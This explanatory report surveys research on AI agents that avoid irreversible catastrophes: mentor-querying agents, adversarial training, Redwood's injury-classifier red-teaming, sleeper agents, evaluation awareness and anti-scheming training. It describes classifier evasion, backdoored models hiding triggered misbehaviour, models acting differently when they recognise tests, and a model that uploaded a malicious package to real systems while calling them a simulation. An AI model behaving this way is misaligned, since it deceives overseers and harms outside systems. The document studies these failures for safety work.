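Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the wrong action carries an average 0.0025% risk of catastrophe. The agent faces a million inputs spread evenly over the sections and asks 1,000 questions, each in a different section. It has to guess on the 90% of inputs that fall in the other sections and is wrong about half the time, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

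### When asking works

The agent fails in this example because the mentor's policy is a long list of unrelated facts. Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help approach zero if the policy is easier to learn and similar situations call for similar actions.

Plaut and colleagues call their assumption about similarity *local generalization*. If an agent in situation x copies what the mentor did in situation x′, the loss in safety is at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′. In their 2025 follow-up, they give the example of two X-rays, one with a 3 mm spot and one with a 3.1 mm spot, which a doctor would normally treat alike. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would fail if the X-rays were described only by spot size, but it could still hold under a description that made the distance between them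 large.

The agent also has to know a learnable class of policies that includes the mentor's. A class is learnable if it has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the largest number of mistakes that a worst-case series of inputs can force on the best possible learner. Some very simple classes have an infinite Littlestone dimension. Suppose the mentor disconnects a power line whenever its load exceeds a cutoff that the agent doesn't know. An opponent who chooses the loads can always pick one in the middle of the range where the cutoff might lie, so the agent can never tell from the mentor's earlier decisions what the mentor would do next.

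*Smoothed inputs* prevent this. The opponent can choose only a probability distribution for each input, one that is not too concentrated in any small region. It is then enough for the class to have a finite *VC dimension*. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the class's policies can assign every combination of two actions, and it is 1 for the cutoff rule.

The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies and gives each a weight. In each round it takes these steps:

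1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor regardless of the input. It then lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks at the action this policy proposes.
3. It finds the most similar stored situation in which the mentor took that same action. If even this one is too different, it asks the mentor and stores the answer. If it is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action.

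The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how much risk each can add. For example, if the agent disagrees with the mentor 100 times and each disagreement adds at most 0.01% to the risk, the total added risk is at most 1%. The agent may act only if the mentor has taken the proposed action in a similar situation.

### Earning reward as well as surviving

An agent could avoid many catastrophes by doing nothing useful. The 2025 follow-up shows that an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor, even if it never starts over and the number of possible states is unlimited.

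This test is harder because Plaut and colleagues now compare separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting point. If the mentor would have gone to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret grows at every later step.

The agent can earn less reward than the mentor by choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same states, or by reaching worse states. Both losses are small if the agent's regret for avoiding catastrophe is small under every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss over T steps is at most T + 1 times that regret. Over 1,000 steps, an agent with a regret of 0.0001 would lose at most about 0.1 points out of a possible 1,000.

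Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because the number of queries is "only barely sublinear" when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. If it takes n numbers, the bound on the share of rounds with a query shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)). The table shows what this means if all the constant factors are 1.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of queries over a million rounds | Rounds needed to bring the share down to 1% |
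|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The bound on average lost reward shrinks at nearly the same slow rate. These are worst-case bounds, and an agent might do much better in practice, especially if it starts with a large record of the mentor's past decisions. But for a system as complicated as a national grid, the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle and guarantees little over any realistic period of use.

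### Bayesian agents that expect the worst

Other researchers obtained similar guarantees with a different method. Their agents consider many *world-models*, which are hypotheses about how the environment responds to actions, and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each as evidence comes in.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a pessimistic agent that can ask a mentor to act for it. If it is 95% pessimistic, it takes its most probable world-models until their combined probability reaches 95%. It judges each plan by the worst result that any of these models predicts, and chooses the plan whose worst result is best. To decide whether to ask for help, it samples one world-model and one hypothesis about the mentor, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds the chosen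 plan's worst result by more than a random margin, or if every plan's worst result is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Designers do not have to describe the event in advance, and nobody has to recognise it when it happens, but it must be simple enough for the agent's world-models to represent.

The proof reverses the argument that an exploring agent will try everything because anything untried might lead to a very high reward. For any event that has never happened, there is a world-model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Until somebody causes the event, no evidence can favor the true model over this one. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep this model under consideration, any plan that would immediately cause the event has a worst case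 of zero, so the agent will choose another plan or call the mentor. It therefore will not try anything new on its own.

The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If β is the share of belief the agent covers, the probability that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the initial probability of the true world-model and c is the initial probability of the doomed version divided by w. With w = 0.001 and c = 0.1, guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 1% requires a β of at least 0.999999. Letting only the mentor act at first can help, because it makes the true model more probable before the agent takes over.

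This agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. But there is no practical way to compute its decisions unless the set of world-models is very simple.

Kosoy gets a stronger result about reward by assuming a simpler world, with a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses. Kosoy also assumes that the agent's adviser never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent acts alone only if every hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the adviser might take the same action, and otherwise delegates to the adviser. It can learn to act almost optimally even if the adviser usually doesn't, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will nearly match the mentor. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on the number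 of delegations grows about tenfold.

Cohen and colleagues also propose Mentee, a safer alternative to their exploring agents. It leaves all exploration to a mentor, whom it consults more often when it expects to learn more. In a simple simulated environment where some mistakes were permanent, it outperformed both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

### Would this work for advanced AI?

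All these guarantees depend on a mentor who is safe and answers in time. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if a high-stakes use of AI has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI there. A blackout as sudden as Spain's would leave a controller little time to consult anyone, and Spain's human operators had never seen one like it either. An agent that copied an operator's mistake would have zero regret, even though the blackout would still happen.

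It is at least easier for a person to say what they would do than to judge whether the AI's plan is safe. Cohen and Hutter point out that some dangerous sequences of actions may be too complicated for people to stumble into, yet people may fail to recognise the danger if an AI begins one. A mentor only has to avoid such danger, whereas the people who blocked actions in the Atari experiments had to recognise it.

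The agent must also notice when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters. The algorithm in the 2025 follow-up needs perfect measurements of similarity, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem. Two sets of grid readings might look almost identical even though one comes from a day when a crucial line needs repair.

An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows how an agent can overlook a change that should make it ask for help. The player is supposed to reach a coin, which in training is always at the far right of the level. Agents often learn to run right instead, and they run past the coin when it is somewhere else. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask a mentor for help and compared several ways of deciding when it should ask.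 Help consistently improved its performance, but when the decision was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had already made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that its internal state did not represent the coin at all, so moving the coin would not have made the situation look unfamiliar to it. This is one agent in one simple game, but a mentor is supposed to prevent this kind of error, and if the mistake had been irreversible, the request would have come too late.

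Finally, the agent must actually follow the algorithm, and a chosen failure violates this assumption. Local generalization can still hold, because it concerns the safety of the mentor's actions, whatever the agent wants, and the mentor can still be wise and available. But a system waiting for a chance to sabotage the grid will not ask for help when the chance comes, since the mentor would tell it to do something else. It might also mislead the mentor about the situation, and then even a careful person could give dangerous advice.

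Developers could try to enforce the rule with a separate program that blocks any action unless the mentor has taken it in a similar situation. If local generalization holds, this limits the harm from each action even if the agent is hostile, but it doesn't limit the number of harmful actions. In the earlier example, 100 mistakes with an added risk of 0.01% each were tolerable because the agent was trying to agree with the mentor. A hostile agent could add the same risk in every round, making a catastrophe practically certain after a million rounds. Developers would also have to prevent the agent from tampering with the program or its measure of similarity.

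The pessimistic agent has a better defence, at least in theory. Cohen and Hutter prove that, if it is pessimistic enough, causing an unprecedented event will probably never help it towards its own goal. If nobody has ever disabled the operators' controls in its experience, it expects to gain nothing by doing so. The proof assumes that designers have written down the agent's goal and decision rule exactly, so developers who train a neural network to behave cautiously do not get the same assurance. The network might learn to ask for help only when asking is rewarded, which would look the same in training as real caution.

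## How would adversarial training supply the missing failures?

An agent that asks for help tries to avoid acting in situations it does not understand. Developers can also put an agent into such situations on purpose, in a harmless setting. In *adversarial training*, they search for inputs on which a model fails and train the model on them. In 2016 Christiano described how this might prevent catastrophes.

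### A judge for disasters that never happened

In Christiano's model, an agent goes through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a *transcript*, a record of everything the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. The developers have a *catastrophe oracle*, a judge that can determine whether any given transcript is catastrophic. For a weak AI system, the oracle could be a human quality inspector.

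The oracle can judge hypothetical events, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. For example, developers could invent a series of voltage readings, feed them to a grid controller and show the oracle what the controller did. If the oracle judges the result to be catastrophic, the controller can learn from the failure without anyone losing power.

Once the agent is deployed, it cannot consult the oracle, because nobody has time to review each action. The method fails if any real episode produces a catastrophic transcript. Christiano therefore judges a method by its probability of catastrophe and by the total reward it earns if none occurs. He compares that reward with that of the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, which assumes such a policy exists.

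This is the online version of the model, in which the agent keeps learning between real episodes. In the batch version, the agent first gets a large number of training episodes in which catastrophes carry no penalty. Only its performance and probability of catastrophe after training matter.

### Searching every environment

If the developers could consult the oracle as often as they liked, they could "harden" any competent learner before each real episode:

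1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show the oracle each transcript.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.

The real episode begins only when a complete search finds no catastrophe. The search has to be repeated before the next episode, since the agent may have changed.

This process ends because a competent learner makes a limited number of mistakes before it learns a policy that never causes a catastrophe, and each catastrophe the process finds is one of those mistakes. Suppose each episode consists of one choice between two actions. The learner considers 1,000 policies, at least one of which is never catastrophic, and takes the action that most of them would take. Whenever the search finds a situation in which that action is catastrophic, the learner discards every policy that would have taken it,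 which is at least half of those remaining. After nine catastrophes, only one policy can be left.

The search is the problem, because the number of possible environments grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Suppose a grid controller receives one of ten possible readings every five minutes. An hour has 12 readings, so there are a trillion possible sequences. A computer that tried a million per second would need about 12 days. A full day has 10^288 sequences, more than any computer could try.

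### Training an adversary to do the searching

Christiano's more practical proposal is to train a second AI system, the adversary, to look for catastrophes. The agent and the adversary take turns, with the adversary playing the part of the environment. The adversary wins if the resulting transcript is catastrophic. Before each real episode, they do the following:

1. Set the count of safe games to zero.
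2. Play a game and show the transcript to the oracle.
3. If it is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and to the adversary's with a reward of +1. Return to step 1.
4. If it is safe, add it to the adversary's data with a reward of −1 and raise the count by one.
5. Return to step 2 until the count reaches a chosen number, N.

Here is an invented run for a grid controller with N set to 3.

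| Game | What the adversary does | What the controller does | Verdict | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cuts a line on a hot afternoon | Reroutes the power | Safe | 1 |
| 2 | Makes the voltage climb | Disconnects equipment that was holding it down | Catastrophe | 0 |
| 3 | Makes the voltage climb again | Leaves the equipment connected | Safe | 1 |
| 4 | Adds a sensor that wrongly shows normal voltage | Trusts the sensor | Catastrophe | 0 |
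| 5 | Repeats the sensor fault | Checks other sensors | Safe | 1 |
| 6 | Makes two sensors fail | Checks other sensors | Safe | 2 |
| 7 | Cuts a line while the voltage climbs | Handles both problems | Safe | 3 |

The win in game 2 leads the adversary to try more voltage problems, which is how it finds the sensor failure in game 4. After game 7, the controller starts a real episode.

In practice, N would have to be much larger. An adversary that still wins one game in five has about a 51% chance of losing three in a row. Even a thousand straight losses would mainly show that this adversary rarely wins. Christiano hopes the adversary will become good enough that if it cannot produce a catastrophe, the real world cannot either.

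The adversary can run into the same difficulty as the agent. If it never wins, it gets −1 in every game, so its rewards don't indicate where to look for failures. It needs some other information about where they are.

### What a rough guess is worth

*Online Learning 2*, a post about an idea from researcher Jessica Taylor, examines how much a rough guess about dangerous situations can help. It uses a *bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options, called arms, and sees only the result of the one it chose. In the grid example, each arm could be a complete control policy.

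Taylor's approach starts with an exploration phase, in which catastrophes happen only in simulation or human overseers merely evaluate the learner's choices. The learner then picks one arm for real use. The payoff of an arm on a given input is:

payoff = R − C/τ

R is the reward, C is the risk of catastrophe and τ (tau) is the risk tolerance. If τ is one in a million, an action that is certain to cause a catastrophe loses a million points. A standard bandit algorithm then needs an enormous number of samples, roughly proportional to (1/τ)², because the penalties are so large and rare.

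The learner can do better by sampling dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for it. Suppose ice storms hit the grid on one day in a million, but the learner simulates them on half of its days. It sees storms 500,000 times too often, so it divides each storm-day penalty by 500,000. A million-point catastrophe then counts as 2 points. The average penalty stays correct, and the results vary far less.

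The guess must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that for some known constant a, it gives each dangerous input at least 1/a of that input's true share of the arm's catastrophes. If a tenth of an arm's blackouts happen in ice storms and a is 100, ice storms must make up at least 0.1% of the simulated days. The method also assumes that at least one arm carries no risk, and it caps the largest penalties. The post proves that any arm that is close enough to the best under the capped penalties is also close to the best under the real ones.

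The number of samples then depends on a instead of 1/τ. If rewards are at most 1, the permitted error is 0.1, a is 100 and τ is one in a million, the new bound is about 80 million times smaller than the standard one, ignoring constant factors. A commenter suggested that testing each arm repeatedly on inputs from the guess would lead to much the same conclusion. According to the reply, the method does amount to this when no risk is acceptable, but it can also trade a small risk against reward.

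A later version of the model drops the separate exploration phase and lets an opponent choose the rewards and risks in every round. The learner chooses an arm and decides at random whether to test it harmlessly or use it for real, but it does not see the result of real use. It needs estimates of how often to test. No estimate can be too low, and their total can be too high by at most a constant factor. With such estimates, the learner's regret and number of tests over T rounds grow in proportion to T^(5/6), whatever the risk tolerance. If the constant factors are 1, it tests in 10% of rounds over a million rounds and in 1% over a trillion.

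These guarantees do not explain where a good guess comes from. If the guess gives no weight to a dangerous situation, the learner may never sample it. A guess based on earlier blackouts in continental Europe could easily have missed the one in Spain. *Online Learning 2* concedes that it may be very difficult to find a guess that works for every arm and every input. It also says the method would fail if an AI system could escape from its training simulation, since catastrophes during exploration would then do real harm.

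### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues found a way to guess where an agent is likely to fail, using data that developers already have. Their simulated humanoid rarely fell after training, but it had fallen much more often while learning. They used the training records to train a second network that predicts how likely the agent is to fail from a given starting position, taking into account how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent's movements contained.

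To test the finished humanoid, they drew 10,000 starting poses, ran only the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and repeated this until the agent fell. They tested a simulated racing car the same way, using 1,000 tracks at a time and counting any collision with a wall as a failure. The table gives the median results for five agents of each kind.

| | Random testing | Testing with the predictor |
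|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a fall | 110,000 | 33 |
| Time to find a fall | 77 hours | 6 minutes |
| Episodes to find a crash | 1,000 | 5 |
| Time to find a crash | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 70 minutes for the humanoid and 5 minutes for the car. With that time included, the search was still 61 times faster than random testing for the humanoid and 27 times faster for the car.

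The predictor only has to rank the starting positions by how likely the agent is to fail from them, so it can pick out the most dangerous ones even if its estimates of how often the finished agent fails are badly wrong. If an early version of the agent fails 100 times as often but in the same positions, developers need only about a hundredth as many episodes to learn which positions are dangerous.

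Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate failure rates, by testing risky positions more often and giving each failure there less weight, as in the ice-storm example. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, they needed 15,000 episodes for the humanoid instead of 510,000, and 750 for the car instead of 11,000.

They used the predictor only to test the agents, though they suggest also training on the failures it finds. They did train the car on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, which is a simple, hand-designed form of adversarial training. This made crashes about 20 times rarer.

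The method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to how the finished agent fails. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran situations from the training records of three simulated agents to see whether the finished agents still failed in them. On a parking task with 4,547 such situations, 71 recorded failures (about 60% of them) became successes, and 20 recorded successes became failures. For a humanoid agent, 439 old failures disappeared and 406 new ones appeared. Past failures are therefore a poor guide to the particular situations in which the finished agent will fail.

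The records still helped to find new failures. Xu and colleagues used them to train a model that predicts, step by step, how an episode will unfold, and then used the model to choose 50 tests. On the parking task, the best version of the model found an average of 14.5 failures that were not in the records, compared with 11.2 for the best rival predictor and 0.5 for random testing. Uesato and colleagues' assumption seems to hold for the kinds of situation that cause failures, even though many individual failures change.

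All these agents fail through incompetence. They fall over, hit obstacles or drive off the road, and their earlier versions did so more often. A controller that would choose to sabotage the grid might have no record of similar failures, since its earlier versions might have been too weak to attempt sabotage. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not enough if the finished agent's failures look nothing like those of its predecessors.

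### Failures the adversary cannot find

An adversary can find problems that ordinary tests almost never reveal. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that matched human performance on average at finding a goal in a maze. A search for difficult mazes found some surprisingly simple ones in which the agents never reached the goal.

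But the result depends on the strength of the adversary. Kohli and colleagues report that many models, mostly image classifiers, appeared robust against weak adversaries, but stronger adversaries reduced their accuracy to essentially zero. Developers who had tested only against the weak adversaries would have wrongly believed their models were robust.

Christiano's main objection to his own proposal is that any adversary may miss some failures. He supposes that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. The 20th then takes about 12 days, the 30th takes 34 years and the 40th takes about 35,000 years. A thousand times as much computing power would find only about ten more failures in the same time. The real world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will produce many kinds of failure that the adversary never finds. If it produced failures a million times as fast as the adversary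 found them, there would be about 20 that the adversary had missed, and even one would be unacceptable in a high-stakes setting.

The doubling is an illustration, and nobody has measured how quickly failures become harder to find in advanced AI. Shah thought an adversary with enough extra information might find every failure that matters, but that it would be very hard to know whether it had. Christiano also warned that adversarial training might take too long to reach a safe policy, or never reach one, though he considered this less likely to be fatal. He did not think the game could work on its own, and hoped to combine it with techniques that make the adversary's task easier, such as letting it look inside the model.

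A stronger adversary would not make up for an oracle that misses catastrophes. Suppose the adversary finds a situation in which the grid controller secretly copies the operators' passwords, but the oracle does not recognise this as a failure. The controller gets no penalty and the adversary gets −1, even though this may be its most important discovery, so training steers the adversary away from such failures. This is one reason the oracle has to be more competent than the agent, as Christiano proposed. Otherwise, the adversary may lose N games in a row partly because it has learned to avoid failures that the oracle cannot recognise.

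## What has adversarial training achieved in practice?

Redwood Research tested adversarial training on language models in a project that Christiano had proposed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues wanted a system that could continue a story without anyone in it ever being injured. They treated each injury as a catastrophe, but because the characters were fictional, the system could fail as often as necessary during training without harming anyone.

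The researchers chose injuries partly because no simple program can reliably recognise them. Ziegler told Filan that real catastrophes will probably also be too fuzzy to define in code, so developers will depend on human judgement, which is slow and expensive. If a program could judge injuries, researchers might be tempted to use it far more often than they could consult people.

### A filter for violent stories

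The system had two parts. The generator, a language model trained on fan fiction, read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. The classifier, a model about a ninth of the size, read all four sentences and estimated the probability that the new one introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and asked the generator for another. Redwood trained the classifier to detect injuries but did not train the generator to avoid them.

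Injuries at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted, and so did illness and death. A sentence also failed if it revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Contractors applied this definition to each example, so they served as the catastrophe oracle in Christiano's scheme. When the contractors were unsure, the researchers trained the classifier to treat the sentence as describing an injury.

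Only about 2.4% of the generator's sentences contained an injury. To give the classifier more injuries to learn from, the researchers used rules of thumb to pick violent passages for the first training set, such as looking for the word "sliced" near a weapon but not near any food. This raised the share of examples with an injury to 10%. A classifier trained on this set alone served as the baseline.

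The researchers then attacked the classifier in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote their own stories on a web page that showed the classifier's estimate. They could submit a story if they believed it contained an injury and the estimate was below 5%. Because they saw the exact number, they could tell whether a change of wording lowered it.

In the second round, GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrased the stories that had worked. The researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, and contractors checked which still contained an injury. People can check a story much faster than write one, so this produced more examples for the same amount of work.

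For the third round, Redwood built a rewriting tool that let contractors disguise an injury one word at a time. It highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's estimate. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the estimate most.

| Source of training data | Examples | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| First set of stories | 166,210 | 10% |
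| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Ziegler and colleagues trained every classifier on 166,210 examples to make the comparison fair. Each time they added examples from an attack, they removed the same number of ordinary ones at random. By the end, about one example in nine came from an attack.

### What the attacks improved

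A classifier that blocks every sentence is useless, even though it never lets an injury through. The researchers therefore asked contractors to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences, and chose the strictest threshold that did not noticeably lower the quality of the stories. That threshold was about 0.2%, so the system discarded any sentence to which the classifier gave a higher chance of an injury.

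This filter rejected between 50% and 60% of the generator's proposals, but contractors still preferred the filtered sentence just over 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so the system could reject half of its proposals and still find a good one. Ziegler and colleagues did not expect every important task to offer so many acceptable options. In an emergency, for instance, a grid controller might have only one action that prevents a blackout, and a filter this strict might block it.

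Redwood first estimated that the baseline classifier reduced the share of sentences with an injury from 2.4% to 0.003%, and that adversarial training reduced it further to 0.002%. Nearly all of this improvement came from ordinary training and the strict threshold. In the final version of the paper, the baseline and the fully trained classifier each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in a test of 100,033 new examples. A classifier that misses 2 on one such test could average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 misses over many such tests, so the test could not have detected even a halving of the failure rate.

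Adversarial training had a larger effect when people were trying to fool the classifier. The table gives the average time a contractor needed to find one failure, with the 95% margin of error in brackets.

| | Baseline classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The time roughly doubled in both cases. For attacks without the tool, the conference abstract of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* gives a tripling, which is within the margin of error of the final measurement.

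Whether a doubling is enough depends on how hard attackers will search for failures, or how many different situations the system will face in use. The time a contractor needs to find a failure would have to double about 14 more times to go from 26 minutes to a year of searching around the clock. Later doublings may also be harder to achieve, since the first removes the failures that are easiest to find.

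The search itself worked well. At the baseline's failure rate, contractors would have had to label about 30,000 random examples to find one failure, which would have cost roughly $10,000. With the tool, finding one cost about $8 of a contractor's time.

The fully trained classifier also caught most of the stories that had got past earlier versions. Most of the stories that got past it also got past the earlier versions, so adversarial training seems to have removed old weaknesses without creating many new ones. The remaining failures were subtler. In the worst of ten examples that got past the baseline, a character exclaims that an injured hand is another character's only one. In the worst of ten that got past the final classifier, a woman in the afterlife sees her father there, which implies that he has died. But a single researcher rated these examples, and there were only ten per classifier.

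Ziegler told Filan that the two measurements loosely correspond to two ways a deceptive system might get through training and fail later. Attacks with unusual inputs correspond to a system that waits for a clear sign that it has been deployed. The failure rate on ordinary inputs corresponds to one that misbehaves rarely and at random, as in Hubinger's calculation. Filan suggested that a system might also steer the world into a situation that training had never covered. Ziegler agreed this was plausible but said the steering would itself be unacceptable behaviour, which the overseers should detect and stop.

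### Redwood's second thoughts

Redwood Research later wrote that its first announcement had been too positive, and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. It had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, but the researchers still found failures in random samples, and adversarial training had not made them less frequent.

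Adversarial training had not removed blatant failures either. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, which was low enough to pass. The rest of the sentence is a jumble about patrol vehicles and night-time spying, because the researcher had repeatedly replaced words with whatever lowered the estimate most.

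Redwood traced some of these failures to its own choices. It had told contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible while keeping an injury in the story, so they wrote borderline cases. In one, a character's remark only hints that she saw somebody's throat cut the day before. The training data therefore included few blatant injuries that had been disguised. The classifier was also too small to learn much from about 6,000 hand-made examples. With an ordinary threshold of 50% instead of 0.2%, it would have passed more than 99% of the tool-made stories in a set held back from training, although most of them contained injuries.

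The researchers also updated the classifier only once while collecting stories with the tool, so contractors who had found a trick that worked could keep using it. Redwood came to suspect that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of these tricks.

If the tool usually leaves some strange wording in its stories, a classifier can block most of them by learning to flag that wording, without getting any better at recognizing injuries. Contractors would then take longer to get an injury past the classifier, but it would miss injuries in ordinary sentences as often as before. Redwood's measurements fit this pattern, although the classifiers missed too few injuries in ordinary sentences to confirm it.

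More rounds of training might have helped. Once the classifier blocked anything with strange wording, contractors would have had to write normal-looking stories, which the classifier could have stopped only by getting better at recognising injuries. Redwood expects the same problem with far more advanced AI. If the attacks are too weak to fool a model, it may learn to defend against those particular attacks without becoming safer in general.

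Redwood showed that adversarial training made its classifier fail less often in ways its trainers had already found. It remained unclear whether the classifier also failed less often in ways they had not found, and it still sometimes failed. Redwood did not think this showed that adversarial training fails, because better execution or an easier task might have given better results.

### When a model learns to recognise the attack

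Later research gave more reason to worry that models learn to recognise attacks. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, studied language models that the researchers had trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in the input. Adversarial training did not reliably remove this behaviour. It could instead teach a model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that the model stopped misbehaving on the attackers' inputs but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

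A grid controller could learn the same lesson. Suppose it would sabotage the grid if it received a message that the safety systems were offline. Its developers write a thousand fake messages saying this and penalize it whenever it responds with sabotage. The controller might learn never to sabotage the grid, or it might learn to do so only when a message carries a code found only in genuine ones. Either behavior would earn a perfect score in training. *Sleeper Agents* shows that a clean result against an adversary can be misleading if a model has such a flaw, though it does not show that ordinary training produces one.

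Testing a defence only against attacks that were not designed for it can also make it look stronger than it is. Kohli and colleagues had reported this for image classifiers, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found much the same for language models. Its researchers designed attacks for each of a dozen published defences, some of which relied on training, and got past most of them. Most of the dozen had originally seemed to stop nearly every attack.

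*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, raises a similar difficulty for any safety training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported on training meant to prevent *scheming*, in which a system secretly pursues a goal of its own. They taught models to reason, before acting, about written rules against covert actions such as lying to users or secretly breaking instructions. Covert actions became much rarer across a wide range of tests but did not disappear. The models also showed signs of recognising tests, and further experiments indicated that they took fewer covert actions when they recognised one. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests.

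Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, the testers measure a failure rate of 8%. If training only improves its ability to recognise tests, so that it spots 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1%, but the model misbehaves as often as before in real use.

*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) calls evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it might be in a test, a "standing confounder" in tests for scheming. The researchers measured it by reading the reasoning models wrote before acting and by asking the models directly. In one set of tests, an ordinary model and a comparison model mentioned that they might be in a test in 6 to 23% of episodes. A *model organism*, a model deliberately prepared to show the behaviour being studied, mentioned it in no more than 1%.

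A low number of this kind is reassuring only if models write down what they notice, which they do not always do. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) adds that if a system's awareness of a test shaped its behaviour and the records do not show this, the result describes how the system acts under test conditions, not in use.

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning,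 despite clear evidence that they were real.

Anthropic then reran the model from points partway through the record, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model admitted more often that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. So its stated belief that it was in a test does not fully explain what it did.

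Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their environment was simulated.

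The drop from 80% to 30% is an improvement on that test, and Anthropic suggests that changes in its training may be responsible. But the newer models were right that the exercise was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to the real world, where the models might behave better or might misread the evidence, as Mythos 5 did.

### Machines that train away known failures

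AI agents now design this kind of training too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures, one at a time, in small models that anyone can download. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to *jailbreaks*, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training.

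Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agent then tried again, repeating the process for up to 48 hours. The agents could see each other's scores and build on each other's methods. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the small model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

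The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method covered:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model tells the truth in 60% of test cases before training and 90% afterwards, the method has closed 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the gap to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five sets of tests, and the agents tried to raise the *geometric mean* of the results, which for two sets is the square root of their product. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one set and none on the other therefore scores zero, so an agent cannot do well by succeeding on only one set. For example, the jailbreak tests disguised harmful requests in three ways: adding a string of text, role play and rewording. A method had to work against all three.

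Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For deception, they closed an average of 85% over several runs, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best human proposal, and the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also somewhat inflated, because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts and some attempts score well by luck.

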